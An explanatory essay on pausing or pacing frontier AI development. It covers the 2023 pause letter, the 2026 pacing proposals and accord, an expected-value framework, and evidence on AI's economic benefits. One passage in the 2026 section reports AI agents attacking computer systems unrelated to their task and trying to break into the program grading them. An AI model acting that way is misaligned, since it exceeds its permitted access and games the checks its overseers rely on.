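# Pausing or continuing the development of language models: how to weigh the risks against the benefits

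## The systems, the pause and how the question arose

A general-purpose language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and often on images and sound, that can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2023, researchers, executives and politicians have argued over whether companies should pause or at least slow development of the most capable ones, known as frontier models. A delay would postpone any benefits from the next models, but it might also make a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe here means an irreversible disaster on the scale of civilization, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI.

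### From text to chatbot

Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this billions of times, on passage after passage. Nobody labels the text as true or false. The training data for GPT-4, the model at the center of the 2023 debate, included right and wrong solutions to math problems and statements that contradict themselves, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*.

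What comes out of pre-training is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Give it a question and it may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers add a second stage. In GPT-4's case this was reinforcement learning from human feedback: people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This stage taught GPT-4 to answer in conversation and to refuse some requests, but it added little raw ability. On multiple-choice exam questions the base model and the finished one did equally well on average, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records. (The division is less clean today, since developers now also use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming.)

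Pre-training gets better results with more compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run a model. The improvement is regular enough to predict. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve had the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C is the compute. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes.

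A model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss, though. OpenAI forecast success rates on some programming problems but had more trouble with other abilities. One test measures whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had tended to do worse on it as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A developer who starts a large training run therefore knows roughly how well the model will predict text but less about what else it will do, which is one reason people worry about the training itself and not only the finished product.

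The last step is deployment, making the trained model available to users. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, through a waiting list, to software developers. It had first spent six months making the model more accurate and harder to misuse. A company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one, or stop training and keep selling the models it already has.

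### What GPT-4 could and could not do

GPT-4 accepted text and images and produced only text. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. It got 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT and the highest grade on the Advanced Placement biology exam. It did poorly on other tests in the same technical report, getting 2 out of 5 in English literature, solving 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles, and ranking below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It also produced made-up facts, did not learn from experience, and had little information about events after September 2021.

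Many newspaper readers saw a simpler description of GPT-4. In late March 2023, Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported for the news agency Reuters, in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, that GPT-4 had impressed users by conversing like a human, composing songs and summarizing long documents. Two days after the first coverage, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* stated that GPT-4 "can hold human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise lengthy documents". The mention of songs probably came from OpenAI's marketing. On launch day, BGR's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4, Which Was Powering Bing The Whole Time* (2023) quoted a product page that lists "composing songs" among writing tasks, next to screenplays.

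The phrase is a slightly misleading description of what was new. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and that it showed when tasks got complicated.

GPT-4 could "compose songs" in the sense that it could write lyrics, name the chords to go under them, and write a melody in ABC notation, which represents music in ordinary letters and numbers so that a language model can process it as text. *Exploring Real-Time Music-to-Image Systems for Creative Inspiration in Music Creation* (2024) tested whether a later version of GPT-4 could read this notation. Given the opening twelve bars of a piece with its title removed, the model described the musical features correctly, though many of them were listed in the notation's header. *MuseCoco* (2023) compared its own music generator with GPT-4, but had to show GPT-4 a sample first because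 music software could not process some of the ABC it produced.

Other software has to turn the models' notation into sound. *Can LLMs "Reason" in Music?* (2024) used one program to convert the notation to a MIDI file, a list of which notes to play and when, and a second program to produce audio. A recording with a singing voice comes from a different kind of model, one trained on sound.

### The letter of March 2023

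The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, 2023, and comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's central request is for all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". News coverage began a week after the letter's date. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By May 5, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

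The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The rules should be strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

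The letter sets a minimum pause of six months and a condition that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Training of stronger models could therefore resume after six months at the earliest, and only if that confidence existed by then. The letter does not specify who would decide whether the condition was met.

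The signatories asked for a capability pause, in which developers stop making models more capable for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Existing models, such as GPT-4, could stay in use. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute denied wanting a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

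No laboratory paused. No government imposed a moratorium either, and OpenAI and its competitors went on to train models well beyond GPT-4.

### How the question came back in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their request is narrower than the one from 2023. They want the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they say do not exist. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

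Amodei went further on September 12, in what Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, describes as a 3,800-word essay. There Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much as an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
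- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains frontier models should monitor their abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check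 it again, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the process. None of these four measures limits how fast a company may advance. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding".

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on November 30 and outlines a possible US law with five elements. Three concern inspection: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and the embedded evaluators from the first essay. The other two are pacing in general and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. As a first step towards that limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier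 before using it in research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January", according to the passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei still rejects a general pause, but this is the only one of the four events of 2026 in which a company announced that a training run would start late. The delay applies to one company for at least six weeks, whereas the 2023 letter called for all companies to pause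 for six months.

The frontier models of December 2026 are also very different from GPT-4. They work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model carries out a long series of steps on a computer, sometimes alongside many other copies. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment under *Pacing the Frontier*, calls their software engineering superhuman, and they have made breakthroughs in research mathematics. They find and exploit security holes in real software. They also do a growing part of the work of building their successors, which Amodei considers the main cause of a sharp acceleration since the summer. Control over them is imperfect. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them, though the damage was minimal.

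### Expected value

A six-month pause would almost certainly cause some loss, but it would lower the chance of something far worse. People usually compare the two by expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a firm has a batch of electric heaters ready to ship. Shipping today brings a profit of $10,000, but there is a 2% chance that the heaters are faulty, and a fault would cost the firm $1,000,000. The expected value of shipping today is 10,000 − 0.02 × 1,000,000, which is a loss of $10,000. A week of testing would lower the profit to $5,000 and the chance of a fault to 1%. The expected value of waiting is 5,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, a loss of $5,000. Neither number is cheerful, but waiting is better by $5,000. (The example leaves out a third option, scrapping the heaters.)

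The same comparison fits in one line. Write C for the cost of the delay, L for the loss if things go wrong, p₀ for the probability of that loss without the delay and p₁ for the probability with it. Waiting is worth it when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Dividing C by L gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability that would justify the delay. For the heaters it is 5,000 / 1,000,000, or half a percentage point. If a week of testing cut the chance of a fault only from 2% to 1.8%, the firm would pay $5,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000, so it should ship.

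So the size of the danger does not settle the matter by itself. A 2% risk that testing cannot reduce is a reason to worry, and perhaps to scrap the heaters, but not to test them for a week. The case for testing depends on how much it would improve on the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the test. The outcome does not show whether the choice was right either, since a firm that ships untested heaters may be lucky and find that they all work.

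If a firm ships a batch every week, its average result will move towards the expected value over time. Humanity gets one try at building very powerful AI, so there is no average to observe, and the probabilities have to come from judgment and indirect evidence. The formula also needs C and L in the same unit, which is easy for heaters but hard when comparing delayed medicines with the deaths of everyone alive. And p₁ can be higher than p₀. If the heaters spent that week in a damp warehouse, the firm would have paid for a delay that made a fault more likely.

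## State what would stop, for whom and for how long

The word "pause" covers both Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run and a worldwide halt that could last decades. We can't assign a value to the cost C or the probability p₁ until we know which pause is meant. A usable proposal specifies what stops, who stops, for how long, and under what conditions the work can resume.

### What stops

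The 2023 letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That is hard to apply, because nobody can measure the power of a model that does not exist yet. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a long halt, instead sets limits on the amount of computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors, and smaller ones would need none. Some models that already existed in 2025 had exceeded the limit for a ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

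A cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve, though. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run just under the cap would match one that needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computation at the start. So the draft also restricts research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but not research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

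A government could instead let companies train new models but not release them. A company could still use an unreleased model internally, including to build the next one. In his second essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block commercial releases as well as internal training and use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

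A narrower pause would stop only the use of new models in AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, which he says may increase.

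The resulting delay is shorter than the wait because the company can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster than the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would take about 11 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays its research by about three days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 18 days.

### Who stops, and what lets them start again

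If one company stops, its customers can buy from another, so the public loses little but most of the danger remains. Amodei sees this problem with voluntary restraint in general, and Stanton quotes him as writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Amodei therefore wants a federal law, with individual states free to set stricter rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports giving states that freedom, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate".

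If one country stops, the pause can last about as long as its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in around six months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates about a year in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published a week after the employees' letter of July 2026. The group reasons that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms, so an American halt would slow China too. It thinks an international agreement could allow a pause of years, potentially decades.

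A pause can end on a set date or when someone judges that a condition has been met. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's delay will last until at least January, and the company will extend it if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. The 2023 letter also combines a date with a condition, but Anthropic judges for itself whether its condition has been met.

The Future of Life Institute dropped the date in its superintelligence statement of October 2025. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that under the statement, nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who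 signed, denies that this is a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and calls it a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The statement sets no limit on training, so a company could argue that its next model falls short of superintelligence and continue developing it. On that reading, the prohibition would stop no work at first, but it would be permanent if the consensus needed to lift it never formed.

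The draft treaty also has no end date. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they ask for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is.

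### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project offers the US government four options, the first of which is a true pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

Under the second option, at least 70% of compute would go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much work is both, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that compute to advance its models would pay for all the research and share the findings with its competitors.

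The third is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period, under which only models that finished training at least nine months ago could help with AI research. This has little effect if progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. It matters most when models improve fast, which is also when the group expects the most danger.

The fourth option caps the risk itself. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance at, for example, 1% per company per month. A company could advance as fast as it liked while its risk stayed below the cap. The group admits that this cap is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group tolerates this because it estimates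 the risk at 75% if development continues at full speed.

The group recommends starting with the simplest option and working towards the fourth, using only one of the middle two along the way. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, but disagree on whether it should begin now. The think tank IFP would start pacing when a company crosses a threshold that regulators have set for dangerous kinds of automated research. Incentives would then push the company's compute and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely.

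| Design | What stops or slows | Who | How long, and what ends it | Do chat and song services keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter, Future of Life Institute | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months, then confidence that effects are positive and risks manageable | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | No date; scientific consensus and public support | Yes |
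| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards stronger general models | All countries, led by the US and China | Unlimited; solutions to the main dangers | Yes, on chips that inspectors can monitor |
| Three steps, Amodei | The rate of unchecked progress | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then all countries | No date | Yes |
| Five principles, Amodei | Unacceptably risky models, early use of new models in AI research, and the industry's overall pace | Frontier companies under US law | Permanent law; 60 to 90 days' wait for each model | Yes, but the government could block new versions |
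| Full pause, AI Futures Project | All work on stronger models | US companies | Temporary, until finer rules are ready | Yes, with more compute |
| Compute floors, AI Futures Project | Most capability research | US companies | Adjustable as regulators measure progress | Yes, with at least 70% of compute |
| Lag, AI Futures Project | Use of models less than nine months old in AI research | US companies | Nine months for each model | Yes, including new models |
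| Risk ceiling, AI Futures Project | Whatever takes a company above the cap | US companies | As long as the estimated risk is too high | Yes, unless running them breaks the cap |

None of these designs starts by switching off existing services. The draft treaty comes closest, since it would require chips to be shut down if inspectors could not verify their use. It was also based on the models of 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Scher and colleagues warn that models able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on use as well as training. Frontier models now do a growing part of that work, so the same reasoning would probably now lead to restrictions on what customers could do with the strongest ones.

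Songwriting would be among the last uses of language models to stop, since older, weaker models can write lyrics and chords. The draft treaty's exemption for particular applications would probably cover audio generators.

Some customers would gain compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a laboratory at full speed gives customers 45% of its compute. On that assumption, the full pause would more than double the compute available to them.

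### What a delay costs

Let B(t) be the benefit per year that people get from AI at time t. Without a pause, it would grow from B(0) today to B(T) at the end of the period under study. Suppose a pause holds the benefit at B(0) for D years, after which it grows as it would have without the pause, but D years later.

Over the whole period, the delayed world gets D extra years at today's level. In exchange it loses the last D years of the original path, which now fall after the period ends. In those years the yearly benefit would have been close to B(T), so

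cost of delay ≈ D × (B(T) − B(0)).

Suppose benefits would have grown from $150 billion to $250 billion a year over five years. A six-month delay would then cost about 0.5 × (250 − 150), or $50 billion. (If benefits grow by a steady $20 billion a year, the exact figure is $47.5 billion, because they average $245 billion a year over the last six months.) Switching off existing services for six months would cost about 0.5 × 150, or $75 billion, even if development continued privately. A shutdown that also delayed development would cost the sum of the two, about $125 billion.

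D is how much later the world reaches a given level of development, which may differ from the length of the pause. If development runs at three quarters of its normal speed for two years, D is six months, the same as for a six-month stop. If only one company pauses, D may be close to zero for the public, but the pause may still hurt the company.

A pause that ends when a condition is met has no single duration D. If it is equally likely to last six months or five years, its expected length is 2.75 years. Entering only the advertised six months leaves out most of the expected delay.

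The answer also depends heavily on T. If counting stops when the six-month pause ends, the delay has cost only $2.5 billion, since benefits would have grown little by then. After five years the figure is $47.5 billion. After ten it is about $100 billion if benefits keep rising by $20 billion a year, and about $133 billion if they keep rising by the same percentage. Because the delayed world stays six months behind, the loss keeps growing unless benefits level off or that world catches up. There is no correct T, but lost benefits and the reduction in danger should be counted over the same period.

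Measuring over a short period makes the loss look larger for policies that take compute away from existing customers. One policy in Gan's model reduces the value of AI services by 13% over five years but by 100% over two, because customers get nothing at first.

Catching up after a pause can greatly lower its cost. During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. Companies could also stockpile training data for later, which the AI Futures Project lists as a weakness of its full pause. In the example, the delayed world is $10 billion a year behind when the pause ends. If it closes that gap steadily over the following year, the cost is $2.5 billion during the pause and $5 billion afterwards, for a total of $7.5 billion instead of $47.5 billion. But a fast recovery uses up the extra time that the pause was supposed to provide, and a sudden jump in capability is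 also dangerous.

### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

One common error is to blame a pause for losing all the benefits of AI. In the example, AI is worth about $1 trillion over the five years, and a six-month delay removes less than 5% of that. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a six-month delay would postpone those cures by up to six months. Anyone who died in the meantime would still lose the chance to be cured. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

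The other error is to assume that nothing else would change, when the comparison should count only the difference between what would happen with the pause and what would happen without it. During a pause, people would go on finding uses for existing models, so benefits would rise above B(0). If half the growth from $150 billion to $250 billion came from wider use of models that already exist, a six-month delay would cost about $25 billion instead of $50 billion. Without a pause, companies might still slow down by themselves, as Anthropic has, or a serious accident might lead governments to impose a harsher stop later.

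A pause reduces the danger only if somebody does something useful with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the behavior that worries him. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers current models far more informative, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

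## Estimate the benefits a delay would postpone

To estimate the benefits a delay would postpone, we need to know how much AI is worth to people each year and how fast that value is growing. Revenue is a poor guide because most users pay nothing. Researchers have instead asked people how much they would have to be paid to go without AI, run randomized trials, looked for an effect of AI in national statistics, and studied what happened when a service suddenly disappeared. Nearly all of this work concerns existing models, which would stay available during a capability pause.

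### What people would accept to go without AI

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a service beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus for AI chatbots in the United States. They asked users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

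One yes or no doesn't reveal a person's price, but the pattern across many people does. If half of those offered $10 turn it down, the median user values a month of AI at about $10. The researchers fitted this curve to the answers:

share who accept an offer of p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)),

where α and β are the numbers that make the curve match the answers best. The median price is the offer that half of users would accept, which works out at e^(−α/β). The average price is the area under the opposite curve, the share who refuse, between $0 and $500. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve gives the surplus for a year. (People who give up a paid service also save the subscription, so there is no need to subtract it.)

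| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a month without AI | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median price | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. American revenue from the same kind of tools was about $7 billion that year. The newest estimate, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year.

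The average is far higher than the median. Half of the users in March 2026 would have gone without AI for a month for roughly the price of a lunch. If every user had the median price, the surplus would be about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure. (The median for 2025 is less certain, since the paper gives it as both $3.39 and $2.27.) Most of the total comes from a minority who want much more money, including the 12% who refused $500. The researchers capped every price at $500, which may make the total too low. But the survey was hypothetical, and people often name higher values when no real money is at stake.

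The figure may also overstate what respondents would lose under a policy that applied to everyone, because each of them imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot may want more money to go without one than a student in a class where nobody has one. That extra loss would disappear if a government switched chatbots off for everyone. The estimate also leaves out people in other countries, the companies' profits, and any harm that chatbots do to users or to others.

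How much benefit a delay would postpone depends on how much of the growth in this figure requires better models. From July 2025 to March 2026 the surplus rose by $56 billion. About $20 billion of that came from new users, valued at the old average price. About $31 billion came from the increase in the average price, applied to the original number of users, and the remaining $5 billion came from applying that increase to the new users. New users can join without a new model. The higher price probably reflects both better models and people finding more uses for them.

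Between March and July 2026, Nguyen found, the value per user fell slightly, so the total grew only because more people used AI. The drop is small and may be noise. Still, frontier models were improving quickly in those months, and it did not make the average user value chatbots noticeably more. (The total includes whatever people get from companionship, emotional support and making songs.)

### Trials at work

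Trials can show whether AI changes what people get done. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial considered here, which followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months in 2023 and 2024. Half of them received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

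Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email on average, and those who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. The time they spent in meetings and the number of documents they wrote did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues think people quickly changed the habits they could change alone but kept those that required their coworkers to change too. The researchers measured how workers spent their time but not the value of what they produced, so we don't know how much the saved hours were worth to the firms.

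METR (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR started a second experiment that August with newer tools. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but neither reduction is clearly different from zero.

METR calls the new data unreliable because the people who benefit most from AI had begun to drop out. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused to do this, even though METR paid them $50 an hour (down from $150 in the first study) to work on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

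The refusals are also evidence of value, and unlike the answers in the choice experiments, they cost people money, though habit may explain some of them. Workers' own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), they thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly people had judged their own speed in earlier research. I would put the true gain for programmers above the 4% to 18% but below a doubling, which is a wide range.

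### Trials in clinics and classrooms

In a trial in Kenya, better advice did not visibly make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The clinics' staff are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work of doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to keep patient records with or without a language model that commented on their decisions.

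The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, they estimated that the model prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures to one more. It is therefore possible that the model has a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

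Expert reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the model's help. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But only about one in fifty patients in the trial did badly, so there was little harm for the model to prevent. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

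Part of the benefit may also have been lost because clinicians often did not follow the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and considered its advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians fully followed that advice in only 20%, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts were unjustified. It is not clear that a smarter model would fix this. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by fifteen cents.

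*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearly positive result in teaching. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science, mathematics and business analytics. The tools included tutors, practice exams and simulated business partners for role-play. The researchers randomly chose which classes got their tools at once and which waited a term. The trial involved 7,200 students, and the exams that measured learning did not allow AI.

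Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally, and by 0.32 when each student did. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Attendance, other signs of engagement, and course ratings did not change significantly. The confidence interval is wide (0.02 to 0.51), and instructors who volunteer to build AI tools are probably more enthusiastic than most. Li and colleagues attribute the success to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. If they are right, other teachers could get similar gains from existing models.

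The wider research on learning is less encouraging. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 1,686 papers for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they had it do the work, but neither use helped consistently. In one trial in Türkiye, giving teachers an AI tool made their students less motivated and did not raise test scores overall, and scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. None of the studies shows whether gains in learning last beyond the short term.

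One of the 52 illustrates the difference between the two uses. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. About three quarters of that gain remained a week later. Students who had used AI to explain things kept their gains, but those who had it draft the essay wrote better only while they had access. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

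Optimistic summaries of research on AI in education deserve some suspicion. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier results. All of them came out positive, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### National productivity

If AI were making an economy more productive, output per hour should eventually rise faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so it shows no obvious boost from AI.

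Brynjolfsson believes AI is already raising US productivity. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he argues that statisticians revised job growth down by about 403,000 while the economy grew strongly, so fewer workers were producing more. The Decoder points out that such data are noisy and that spending on data centers could explain the growth. Building a data center adds to gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not anyone later uses the chips productively. In July 2026, Axios (2026) still treated AI's share of the recent productivity surge as an open question.

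A real benefit might not show up yet for several reasons. Economists describe a J-curve for technologies with many uses, in which firms first spend time and money reorganizing their work, which holds down measured productivity, and the gains come later. Free services hardly count in GDP. People may also spend the time they save on something other than work. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing data from home devices and found that adopting AI led to much more leisure browsing but no change in time spent on productive tasks. More leisure is a benefit, but it doesn't raise output per hour.

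The expected effect on national productivity is also small compared with its usual fluctuations. The 1.3 hours a week that Copilot saved is about 3% of a 40-hour week. If a quarter of all workers had such a tool and turned all the saved time into output, national productivity would be about 0.8% higher. Spread over three or four years, that gain would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that influences the economy.

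Forecasts of the economic gains from AI differ a lot. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson's expectation of "massive productivity gains" with the view that very large national gains are hard to get from what current models do. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) estimates that generative AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In an economy of $30 trillion, 1.5% is $450 billion a year. The estimate relies on limited early data and predates the models of 2026, so it may well be too low.

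Adding this $450 billion to the consumer surplus would be wrong. Almost half of the people in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, so the payment they wanted for giving it up presumably already included some of its value to them at work.

### When access suddenly stops

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more.

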